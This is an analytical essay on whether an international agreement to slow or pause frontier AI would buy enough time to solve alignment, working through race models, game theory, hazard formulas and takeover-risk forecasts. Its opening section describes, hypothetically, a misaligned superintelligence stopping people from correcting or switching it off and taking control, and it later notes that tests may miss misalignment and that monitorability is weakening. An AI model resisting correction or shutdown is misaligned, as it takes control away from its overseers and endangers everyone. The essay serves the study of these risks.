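# Would international coordination give AI developers enough time to solve alignment?

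## The argument that coordination buys time, and the steps it needs

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend, even when it is very capable and no one is observing it. A system is misaligned if its aims or behaviour depart from that intent. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests the most advanced models, wrote in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that "Alignment is not solved" and that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended. One of the recent incidents behind that judgement happened during the institute's own testing.

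The larger fear concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. A misaligned superintelligence would achieve more of its goals if nobody could correct it or switch it off, and it might be able to stop people from doing either. The usual term for this outcome is takeover, meaning that AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. Researchers disagree about how likely this is, and nobody has a tested method for ruling it out. The institute told the British prime minister in a letter that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

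### Why people want an agreement

The case for an agreement starts from the fact that safety research takes time. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI developer Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, argues, roughly, that if developers lack the time at each stage to make sure the next generation of systems won't destroy humanity, one generation eventually will.

Competition shortens the time developers have to solve alignment. A developer that stops to run more tests may lose customers, investors or a military advantage to a rival that does not. The resulting incentive to move faster and spend less on safety is called race pressure.

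A cautious developer can do only a little about this alone. It can build up a lead and then use it to work on safety, which Carlsmith calls burning a lead. This gives it lead time, the months or years it can devote to safety before a rival catches up, but in a close race that time is short. Or it can drop out and publish safety research for everyone's benefit, but the developers that continue still pose a danger. Anthropic's example shows how small a unilateral step can be. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention has time to keep up. Two months later, the company committed to waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve future ones, a delay that could grow over time, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit'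 on AI* (2026). These limits explain the interest in restraint that binds rivals together, through domestic regulation for companies in the same country and an international agreement for the rest.

Such an agreement could require a slowdown, a pause or a halt. In a slowdown, capability research continues, but more slowly than developers could manage. In a pause, it stops for a limited time while safety research continues. In a halt, it stops until agreed conditions are met, with no end date. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, advocates Plan A, a verified US-China slowdown that would delay superintelligence to 2040. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted an agreement for a halt. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) illustrates the disagreement with a car driving through thick fog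 somewhere near the Grand Canyon. In this analogy, Amodei proposes slowing from 90 km/h to 50, and Häggström wants the driver to stop. (After reading about the 14 days, Häggström revised the 50 to 85.) The analogy favours stopping because it leaves out the possibility that the fog may thin as the car moves, which advocates of a slowdown count on. Much of the dispute is about whether it does.

### How things stand

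The question has become urgent because developers may have little time. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so capable that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without it. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it historically did, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. This is a single estimate for one company, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. But less than three months earlier, even in the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model-based forecast, the chance of a speed-up this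 large by November was below 4%. Lifland and colleagues add that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

Governments are discussing AI but have so far set no binding international limit on how capable an AI system anyone may build. After their September 2026 summit, the US and China announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting incidents (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The summit produced no binding agreement on AI (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026). In November the two presidents agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, though neither side explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of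 military AI*, 2026).

On 30 November, the British Prime Minister's Office proposed a "Manchester Compact" in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Under the compact, humans would always keep control of AI systems, developers would disclose risks and incidents, and independent experts could check developers' work. The proposal is for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and the leaders' summit is in November of that year. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, the leaders could be signing after the system they hoped to prepare for already exists. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has acknowledged that the world cannot wait for the summit. Britain's powers at home are also limited. Cavanaugh and Camilleri pointed out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that the AI Security Institute cannot legally compel a company to share a model. In *Guardrails for growth*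 (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed a "power to stop" among the gaps in British regulation.

### The five steps

Suppose governments do reach an agreement. For it to prevent a catastrophe by way of an alignment solution, five things have to happen:

1. The agreement holds. The states and companies able to build dangerous systems join it and keep to it.
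2. Developers use the time for safety, and not mainly for new products or for getting ready to sprint when the limits lift.
3. The research succeeds. Someone finds a way to make very capable systems reliably do what their developers intend.
4. Developers and regulators correctly recognise the success.
5. Developers put the solution to use before the agreement ends.

Each step sounds achievable. Give each one, purely for illustration, a probability of 0.8 on the condition that all the earlier steps have gone well. The chance that all five hold is then

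0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33,

or about one in three. The multiplication does not assume that the steps are independent, since each figure already takes the earlier successes as given. Nobody has measured any of these probabilities, and the point of the exercise is only how quickly good odds shrink along a chain. Perfect diplomacy, which would raise the first figure from 0.8 to 1, lifts the total to just 0.41. To get the whole chain up to 0.8, each step would need a probability of about 0.96.

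Whether 0.8 is too generous for the first step depends partly on what each side gains by cheating. Carlsmith gives an example with two countries. The chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first and 60% if the rival does. If neither rushes, the eventual chance is 10%. If the rival is certain to rush, you do better to rush too, since 50% is lower than 60% and you would rather win. If the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, and winning is probably not worth that. So each country wants to do what the other does, which game theorists call a stag hunt. This is more hopeful than the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, because an agreement mainly has to assure each side that the other is holding back. Carlsmith adds that real governments may not fit the model, since one that does not believe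 in the risk at all will rush regardless.

The example also exposes a dependence that the list of steps hides. Everything turns on the 10%, and that figure is low only if waiting makes the eventual system safer. Replace it with 50%, count only the final outcome, and each country does better to rush whatever the other does: the stag hunt has turned back into a prisoner's dilemma. A government that has lost faith in the research therefore loses one of its reasons to keep the agreement. (It may have another, which is to avoid building the thing at all.)

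### What happens when a step fails

On these numbers, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one step fails. The consequences depend heavily on which step fails, so this is not the chance of catastrophe.

| Step that fails first | Chance at 0.8 per step | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| The agreement holds | 0.20 | Racing resumes, with whatever safety work researchers finished in the meantime |
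| Developers use the time for safety | 0.16 | The same problem at a later date |
| The research succeeds | 0.13 | Continued restraint, if people can see the failure |
| People recognise the success | 0.10 | Developers hold back a system that is in fact safe |
| Developers use the solution in time | 0.08 | Someone builds a dangerous system without it |

An agreement that collapses early may still do some good. Carlsmith thinks limited or temporary restraint can make a significant difference, and the results of a few more years of safety research would still be available after the agreement ended.

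Visibility matters most when alignment research fails. If everyone can see the failure, the parties can extend the agreement and keep working. As long as they all hold back, nobody builds the dangerous system, whether or not anyone knows how to align it. This is why some people who have little hope for alignment research in the near future still support a halt.

Even with an agreement, developers could deploy a misaligned system if alignment research fails and the tests don't detect the problem. The developers could keep to the agreement, spend the years on safety and wait for the evidence. Regulators could then examine the results, see nothing wrong and let them proceed. The agreement would not prevent this, because the parties designed it to end when the evidence looked good.

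Suppose the research has a 0.8 chance of success, as before, and the tests give the right answer 80% of the time whether or not the solution works. The chance of getting a working solution that passes the tests is then 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the chance of getting one that passes but doesn't work is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. About 6% of passing results are therefore false. If the problem is harder and the research has only a 0.3 chance of success, the same tests give probabilities of 0.24 and 0.14, so more than a third of passing results are false. The harder alignment is, the more accurate the tests need to be before anyone should act on their results.

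### Three different doubts

Sceptics of the argument can accept that an agreement would help and still doubt that it would lead to a solution to alignment. They have different reasons for this doubt, which call for different remedies.

Alignment might take longer to solve than any agreement could plausibly last, or it might have no solution that works for superintelligence. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists a fatalistic version of this among the objections people were raising at the time, that if you slow AI down, you will probably just die a few years later. Today's evidence does not settle the matter. The AI Security Institute's directors told Burnham that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (Faisal, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, 2026), but the lack of a method after some years of research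 under race pressure is weak evidence of what several decades without that pressure might yield. If alignment does prove that hard, the reasonable response is to make restraint last. Grace allowed for this by describing a halt on certain kinds of AI until researchers can be confident they are safe, which might be permanent for systems that are intrinsically unsafe.

Researchers might also find a working solution and be unable to tell it from a broken one. They need to know how a very capable system behaves when nobody is observing it, but a test is a form of observation. More years help with this only if they bring better ways of checking, and some current trends are making checking harder. The AI Security Institute found in its testing that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

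The remaining doubt is that, even if alignment can be solved and success can be checked, an extra year of research might contribute very little because something other than time is holding the work back. One objection on Grace's list is that safety work goes best just before someone builds the dangerous system, so the right plan is to get as close as possible and then stop. Someone who believes this can fully support an agreement and still think that a pause today would waste most of its value. Carlsmith thinks the bottleneck is that human alignment researchers are too scarce and too slow, and that AI systems will have to do much of the work. He thinks the amount of time those systems get still matters. But the value of a year would also depend on how capable the systems are, and an agreement that stops capability research would limit their capability.

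## How much of the danger comes from racing

An agreement can directly reduce the pressure to race, but it does not by itself solve alignment. If developers take risks mainly because a rival might overtake them, removing that threat would make the outcome much safer even with today's methods. But if a developer in no hurry would still face most of the danger, the agreement's value depends on what researchers do with the extra time. Economists and philosophers have built several models of the race, and a well-known early one shows how an assumption can determine how much of the danger a model attributes to racing.

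### A race in which rivalry causes all the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill, c, between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety precautions, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

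The teams also care who wins. A team gets a payoff of 1 from its own success, 0 from a disaster and 1 − e from a rival's success, where e is enmity. A team doesn't mind who builds the AI if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

In the simplest version, no team knows how skilled anyone is, itself included. Start with every team at the same level of safety, and let one of them cut its precautions by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so it gains εse/µ. But it would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those cases it has now made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. The teams keep cutting until the gain no longer exceeds the cost:

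se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en).

(If µ/(en) is more than 1, the teams take full precautions.) The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en). A high µ means that skill decides the race and cutting corners gains a team little. With µ = 1, the formula gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

Coordination lowers the risk in both columns. Merging five hostile teams into two cuts it from 80% to 50%, and then halving the hostility between those two eliminates it. Armstrong and colleagues recommend joint projects, shared technology and trust-building for this reason.

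Later work supports the point about the number of competitors. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide their resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. With more firms, more of the industry's resources go into speed. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in a summary by UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

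The models give different results on openness. Armstrong and colleagues find that risk rises when teams know one another's skill. For two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that secrecy makes cheating more attractive, because a firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose once and cannot react to each other, while Fudenberg and Koh's two firms adjust their speed continuously. Parties to an agreement who can watch each other and respond are closer to the second case.

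### The danger that full precautions leave

A team with no rival wins whatever it does, so it has no reason to choose anything below s = 1, which means no risk at all. Racing causes all the danger in this model because Armstrong and colleagues assume that a careful enough team is always safe. That simplification is sensible for studying races, but it treats alignment as solved, since every team knows how to build a safe AI and only has to choose whether to do it. Fudenberg and Koh make a similar assumption. In their model, safety research raises a threshold at a steady pace, and firms that keep their capabilities at or below it run no risk.

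It is easy to drop the assumption. Let f be the chance of disaster that remains even when a team takes every precaution it knows of. The winner then succeeds with probability (1 − f) × s. The gain from cutting corners and its cost both shrink by the same factor, 1 − f, so this factor cancels and the teams choose the same s as before. The total risk becomes

1 − (1 − f) × s.

For two hostile teams with µ = 1, s is still 0.5. If they coordinate perfectly, s rises to 1 and the risk falls to f.

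| Risk that full precautions leave (f) | Risk with a race | Risk with perfect coordination | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0% | 50 points |
| 10% | 55% | 10% | 45 points |
| 30% | 65% | 30% | 35 points |
| 80% | 90% | 80% | 10 points |

Ending the race lowers the risk only to f. The harder alignment is, the less this achieves on its own, and the more safety depends on research that lowers f. Nobody knows which row of the table is closest to the truth. The top rows fit the view that current methods would work if developers applied them carefully, while the bottom rows fit the view that nobody yet has a method that would work. On the second view, an agreement is mostly a way to get research time or to avoid building the system.

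### When restraint is stable

The same residual risk affects whether an agreement holds. Supporters of racing often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates that view with example payoffs before arguing against it. In the example, a country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival does.

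In Carlsmith's two-country stag hunt, by contrast, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country rushes and wins the race, and 10% if neither country rushes. Suppose, for illustration, that a future led by your country is worth 1, one led by the rival 0.5, a shared one 0.75, and extinction 0. (Carlsmith says only that the shared future lies between the other two.) If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and holding back is worth 0.9 × 0.75 ≈ 0.68. If the rival's values mirror yours, neither country gains by rushing alone, so restraint is stable even without penalties.

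Now let the 10% vary. Restraint beats rushing only if

(1 − eventual risk) × 0.75 > 0.5,

which means an eventual risk below one third. If the two countries dislike each other more, so that a shared future is worth only 0.6, the limit drops to about 17%. Waiting therefore has to do more than make the world somewhat safer. It has to bring the risk under a limit that gets stricter as enmity grows. Negotiators can work on the enmity, but the eventual risk depends on how well alignment research goes.

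*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an online essay, appears to avoid this dependence because its argument relies only on the chance of doom from building now and how bad doom is compared with winning. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of doom is enough to make mutual restraint stable. If doom is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. But the calculation gives restraint a value of zero by assuming that nothing happens if nobody builds, which describes a permanent halt. If the parties mean to build later and waiting has not lowered the risk, doom is as likely after restraint as after a rush, so only the advantage of winning is left to compare.

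### Labs with and without a prize for coming first

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much of developers' speed comes from rivalry. The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research. A lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake.

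| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs choose separately, with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule, with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The first row is an input. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then set how strongly the prize attracts labs so that racing labs would choose 50%. The other rows are results, which are also illustrative and depend on the assumption that safety knowledge keeps accumulating over time. When Gan removes that assumption, labs don't slow down at all, whether they are racing or under the common rule.

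The mechanism is a comparison that each lab makes month by month. A lab accepts another month of delay only if the month lowers the total hazard by enough, and Gan calls that amount the lab's hurdle. For N racing labs it is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where r is the monthly discount rate (how much less a lab values a payoff that comes a month later), κ is how strongly a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With Gan's figures this is 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3%. Without the prize only the first term remains, 0.75%. A common rule brings the hurdle down to 0.25%, because the labs acting together count all the danger that speed creates, while a lab choosing alone counts only its own third.

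Rivalry therefore has two effects. Labs chase the prize, and each ignores most of the harm its speed does to the others. The prize's share of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule depends on which effect is removed first. Removing the prize first closes 91% of the gap. Removing it second, after making each lab count all the danger its own research adds, closes only 39%, because the two effects multiply each other. The average of the two figures is 65%, and it falls to 44% if the racing risk is 25% instead of 75%. An agreement that binds every lab removes both effects, so the split matters less to diplomats than to anyone hoping to fix just one.

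In the model, partial measures reduce the risk much less than a common rule. If one lab adopts the 0.06% share alone, its rivals cut their share only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule. More safety work helps, but labs offset some of the benefit by going faster. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, racing labs increase capability research to 75%, and the risk falls to 54%. With the same safety share under a common rule, the risk is 4%. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so in the model it does not slow the race.

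The last row of the table matters most for a short agreement. It shows that a year's delay still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe, even under a perfect common rule.

### Haste without a rival

Gan's common rule slows the labs so much partly because they believe they face a 75% chance of losing everything. The rule serves the labs' own interests and ignores harm to anyone else. Profit gives labs a reason to hurry even when they act together. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms earn more when both advance equally, and only the danger to their own future profits gives them a reason to slow down.

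Fear of catastrophe slows labs less when the danger looks small. Gan finds that when the risk of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, labs choosing separately would put more than half their computing power into capability research even with no prize to win. The same figures imply that below about 4%, labs would do so even under a rule designed for their joint benefit. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers in which the median estimates of the risk of catastrophe are between 5% and 10%.

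Labs and governments act on the risk they believe in, so those who doubt the danger behave as they would if AI were safe. A government that puts the risk at 1% might still sign an agreement, perhaps to hold back a competitor, but it would have good reason to ask for weak standards and an early end. A treaty can change what such a government expects its rival to do, but only evidence about AI systems is likely to change its view of the danger.

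People who fully accept the danger may also be in a hurry, even without a competitor. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people alive today and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. People now have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom estimates that they could expect about 1,400 if superintelligence ended ageing. On life expectancy alone, launching at once beats never launching unless the risk of killing everyone is above about 97%. Waiting for safer systems can still be worthwhile, but in most of Bostrom's cases the best delay is under ten years. When safety research is very slow, the best delay is often even shorter, because waiting reduces the risk only a little while people keep dying.

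Carlsmith replies that future generations deserve a lot of weight, and that waiting does only modest harm. Carlsmith estimates that an average person has about a 0.75% chance of dying each year, and that the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI is about 0.1%. Given those figures, waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. Carlsmith expects research to lower the risk by that much annually for years, though perhaps not for decades.

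The people in charge may weigh this differently from the public. Bostrom notes that old and seriously ill people have more to gain from an early launch than the young and healthy. In the discussion under *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a commenter points out that fast development could determine whether a particular leader dies of old age or lives almost indefinitely. The essay's author doubts that government leaders think this way yet but suspects that some heads of AI companies might.

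Someone also has to decide when a pause ends. Within one country, a regulator with no AI project of its own could do it. Carlsmith sees no neutral body that could play the same role between rival states, so the people judging whether a system is safe may work for governments that want to use it. Political pressure could also prolong a pause. In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (2026), an informal online conversation, antra, a contributor at Anima Labs, predicts that ending a pause would be virtually impossible politically, because businesses threatened by AI would want to keep it and skilled lobbyists would push for whatever paid best. This is an opinion about politics, unsupported by any case of an AI pause. But pressure to end a pause early or to prolong it would exist even if every party kept the agreement, and either could override the evidence about safety. Bostrom similarly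 points out that safety tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

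## How much risk added time removes

If rivals keep an agreement and use the added time for safety research, the benefit depends on how much that research lowers the later chance of catastrophe. Carlsmith estimates that waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by even 0.1 to 1 percentage points. Two published sets of estimates imply much larger reductions. Both are judgments, and the key number in the month-by-month economic model comes from one of them.

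### What forecasters have guessed

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts possible futures by how much political will there is to deal with misaligned AI, because this largely determines how much lead time safety researchers get. Under Plan A, strong international cooperation provides about ten years, along with heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled takeoff. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. Under Plan C, the leading AI company uses its lead of two to nine months to work on the problem, then makes a quick handoff, letting AI systems manage further AI development and its safety. Under Plan D, a small team works with limited computing power inside a company that gives it little support. Under Plan E, there is almost no dedicated effort.

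Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. The plans differ in much more than time, so the 68-point gap does not measure how much risk ten added years would remove. Greenblatt also considers how likely each plan is, and concludes that people should mostly work on improving Plans C and D, even though Plan A is much safer.

The other pair of figures comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. Gan took the 18-month takeoff period and its 75% risk from a worked example in that paper, where 75% is the chance of irreversible AI takeover if companies go at full speed. Regulation built on safety cases could reduce that chance to around 40%. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to build or use. Under this regulation, independent assessors with the same access as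 employees would estimate the risk each company was running, and the government would cap that risk.

The AI Futures Project offered these numbers "for the sake of example" and described itself as highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. Time explains only part of the 35-point drop, because the rules would also reward a company for withdrawing a model that it had caught misbehaving, or for choosing a safer but more expensive design. The time involved is also short. The example has the United States regulating alone, and the group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. It thinks an international agreement could buy years and potentially decades. (The slowdown in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* buys ten years.)

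A 40% chance of takeover is still very high. It is roughly 1% per company per month, and the AI Futures Project contrasts this with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

### How Gan's model turns months into risk

Gan's work on racing labs rests on an account of how danger builds up during takeoff and how research reduces it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, sets that account out in full. Capability, F, rises from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end. At each moment there is a hazard, the chance per month that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet:

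hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × e^(−S).

h(F) is the state hazard, the danger of using a model of capability F. It accumulates with time, because each month gives the model more chances to act against its developers' intentions. k(F) is the step hazard, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It accumulates with each unit of capability gained. Going twice as fast doubles the step hazard per month but halves the number of months, so the total step hazard for a given advance is the same at any speed.

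S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves both kinds of hazard at every later level of capability.

If the hazard summed over the whole takeoff period is H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. A 75% probability corresponds to H = 1.386.

Slowing down can therefore make things worse. A slower lab spends more months at every level of capability, which adds state hazard, and it still has to take all the same steps. Extra months help only by adding to S. In Gan's example, a slowdown stretches the takeoff period from 18 months to 30, and if safety research achieves nothing in that time, the chance of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points.

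Early pauses reduce risk a great deal if the alignment research done during them works, because most of the danger comes late. In Gan's full-speed scenario, the hazard climbs from about 0.005 a month at the start to 1.2 a month at the end, and three quarters of the total falls in the last three months. The hazard can exceed 1 because it is a rate, and a constant 1.2 would mean about a 70% chance of catastrophe within one month. A developer that pauses at the start can therefore do research while its model is still fairly harmless, and use what it learns to protect itself when models become dangerous.

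### A 12-month pause, worked through

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives a formula for the simplest case. A lab pauses for L months at the start of the takeoff period, continues its usual safety research, and then follows exactly the path it would have followed anyway. Its computing power does not grow during the pause. If the yield is σ, meaning that S grows by σ each month, the total hazard is

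H = (h(0)/σ) × (1 − e^(−σL)) + e^(−σL) × 1.386.

The first part is the danger of waiting, which shrinks as knowledge accumulates. The second is the danger of the later takeoff, scaled down by what researchers learned in the pause. Gan's scenario has h(0) = 0.00235 a month and σ = 0.086, so each month of research removes about 8.3% of all later hazard. Over 12 months, e^(−σL) is 0.356, and

H ≈ 0.018 + 0.493 = 0.511,

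which is a 40% chance of catastrophe. The year of waiting costs 0.018 and saves 0.893.

The 75% risk without a pause and the 40% risk with a year's pause are both inputs to Gan's model, not findings. The 40% is the AI Futures Project's guess about safety-case regulation, which Gan assumes is equivalent to a 12-month pause, and σ = 0.086 is the value that makes the formula return 40%. Nobody has measured how much risk added time removes. Gan points out that Amodei's argument that current models make safety research much more productive than it was a few years ago is a reason for optimism, but doesn't quantify the reduction in risk.

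The hazard in the formula would be hard to measure even with good data. Researchers can count how often a model lies in a test, but the hazard concerns an event that has never happened and that nobody could learn from afterwards. They would have to show how much a given improvement on the test lowers the chance of that event.

So the formula is most useful for comparing different values of σ. With half the yield, the same pause leaves a 57% chance of catastrophe. With zero yield, it leaves a 76% chance, slightly higher than with no pause, because the lab spends a year exposed to risk from its existing model without learning anything.

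A pause at the start reduces risk if σ × 1.386 is greater than h(0). The break-even yield is only 0.0017 a month, or 2% of the value Gan uses. At about 5% of that value, a year's pause removes one full percentage point of risk, the top of Carlsmith's range. On these numbers, even someone very pessimistic about alignment research can favour a pause, provided that waiting with today's systems is as safe as h(0) implies.

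Greenblatt's two figures provide a rough check on Gan's yield. Lowering the risk from 75% to 7% means cutting H from 1.386 to 0.073, a factor of 19. Spread evenly over ten years, that reduction gives a yield of about 0.025 a month, less than a third of Gan's. This calculation attributes the whole difference in risk between Plan A and Plan E to time, although the plans also differ in other ways. At that rate, a 12-month pause would lower the risk from 75% to only about 65%.

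The two estimates could both be right if research gets harder as it goes on. In Gan's formula, each month removes the same share of the remaining hazard. If the yield instead started at 0.086 and halved every year, because researchers did the easiest work first, one year of pause would leave 49% of the hazard and five years would leave about 32%. With a constant yield, five years would leave 3%.

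### What labs do with the year

How much risk a 12-month pause removes depends heavily on how developers use the time. In Gan's scenario, a pause frees the half of a lab's computing power that normally goes to capability research. The table shows the results of three ways of using the pause, at the yield Gan uses.

| Use of computing power during the pause | Speed of learning | Chance of catastrophe afterwards |
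|---|---|---|
| All of it serves customers | 0.5 times the usual speed | 57% |
| Safety research keeps its usual 5% | The usual speed | 40% |
| Safety research also gets the freed 50% | 2.16 times the usual speed | 15% |

Gan assumes that half of normal learning needs no dedicated computing power (for example, people learn from watching models in use), which is why the first row still shows progress. The other half has diminishing returns, so an elevenfold increase in the safety share only about doubles the speed.

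The gap between the first row and the last is 42 points, larger than the gain from an ordinary pause over no pause. A treaty that stops capability research without requiring safety research could miss most of the possible benefit. A safety research requirement is also harder to enforce because, as the AI Futures Project expects, much real research will mix safety and capabilities. It proposes making companies publish the work they do with their safety allocation. A company that secretly used that allocation to improve its models would then be paying for research that its competitors get free.

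Developers could also learn more about safety without delaying capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines the effect of moving computing power from customers to safety research. If customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during takeoff, and the lab does more of the safety work early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If it starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. By these estimates, a lab in a race could get a substantial part of the benefit of a pause by using more of its computing power for safety, though rivals could take the customers it turned away.

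### If the research might not work at all

The calculations so far use a known yield. A reader who doubts that alignment research works may instead think there is, say, a 70% chance that the yield is 0.086 and a 30% chance that it is zero. The risk after a pause is then a weighted average of the risks in the two cases. For a 12-month pause, it is 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 76%, or about 51%. The next table repeats the calculation for longer pauses, with computing power again held constant.

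| Length of pause | Yield 0.086 | Half that yield | Zero yield | 30% chance of zero yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 12 months | 40% | 57% | 76% | 51% |
| 24 months | 18% | 41% | 76% | 36% |
| 36 months | 8% | 29% | 77% | 29% |
| 60 months | 3% | 14% | 78% | 26% |
| 120 months | 3% | 6% | 81% | 26% |

In the last column, the first added year removes about 24 points of risk, the second about 15, and the third less than 7. The fourth and fifth together remove about 3, and the next five remove nothing.

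The curve flattens because more time lowers the risk only if research works. After 60 months, the case in which research works contributes about 2 percentage points to the total risk, while the case in which it doesn't contributes 0.3 × 78%, or 23 points, however long the pause lasts. The risk after a long pause therefore levels off near the chance that research does not work multiplied by the risk of going ahead without a solution. If going ahead without a solution were certain to be fatal, the risk would never fall below 30%.

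Using the average yield in the formula hides this floor. The average here is 0.7 × 0.086, or about 0.06 a month. For a 12-month pause, using it gives a risk of 50%, almost the same as the correct 51%. For a 60-month pause, it gives 7%, less than a third of the correct 26%.

The floor on risk exists because developers in this calculation resume on schedule whatever has happened. If they could see that alignment was still unsolved and stayed stopped, most of the 23 points would disappear while they remained stopped. Evidence about what the added time yields may therefore be worth more than additional years.

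The zero-yield column also depends on computing power staying constant. In a more realistic version, Gan lets it keep growing. A 12-month pause at the start then lowers a lab's risk by about 4.7 points even if the lab learns nothing, because it restarts with more computing power and spends fewer months in the dangerous late stages. This odd result follows from the assumption that a step is equally dangerous at any speed. If faster steps are more dangerous, the computing power that builds up during a pause, usually called an overhang, could make the restart more dangerous than the original race.

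### Early months and late months

The AI Futures Project and Gan's basic scenario differ on when to use the added time. The AI Futures Project argues that developers should slow down most in the later part of takeoff, because moving too quickly is more dangerous then and smarter AI systems can help with the research. It objects that fixed limits on computing power add most of their time early, at relatively low levels of capability.

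In Gan's scenario, by contrast, a pause reduces risk most at the start. A short pause lowers the total hazard by the yield multiplied by the hazard still to come, minus the hazard during the pause. With the usual safety research, a one-month pause at the start lowers it by 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. The reduction shrinks as takeoff proceeds, and from month 15.9 of 18 a pause does more harm than good. By then the model is dangerous even while the lab pauses, and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

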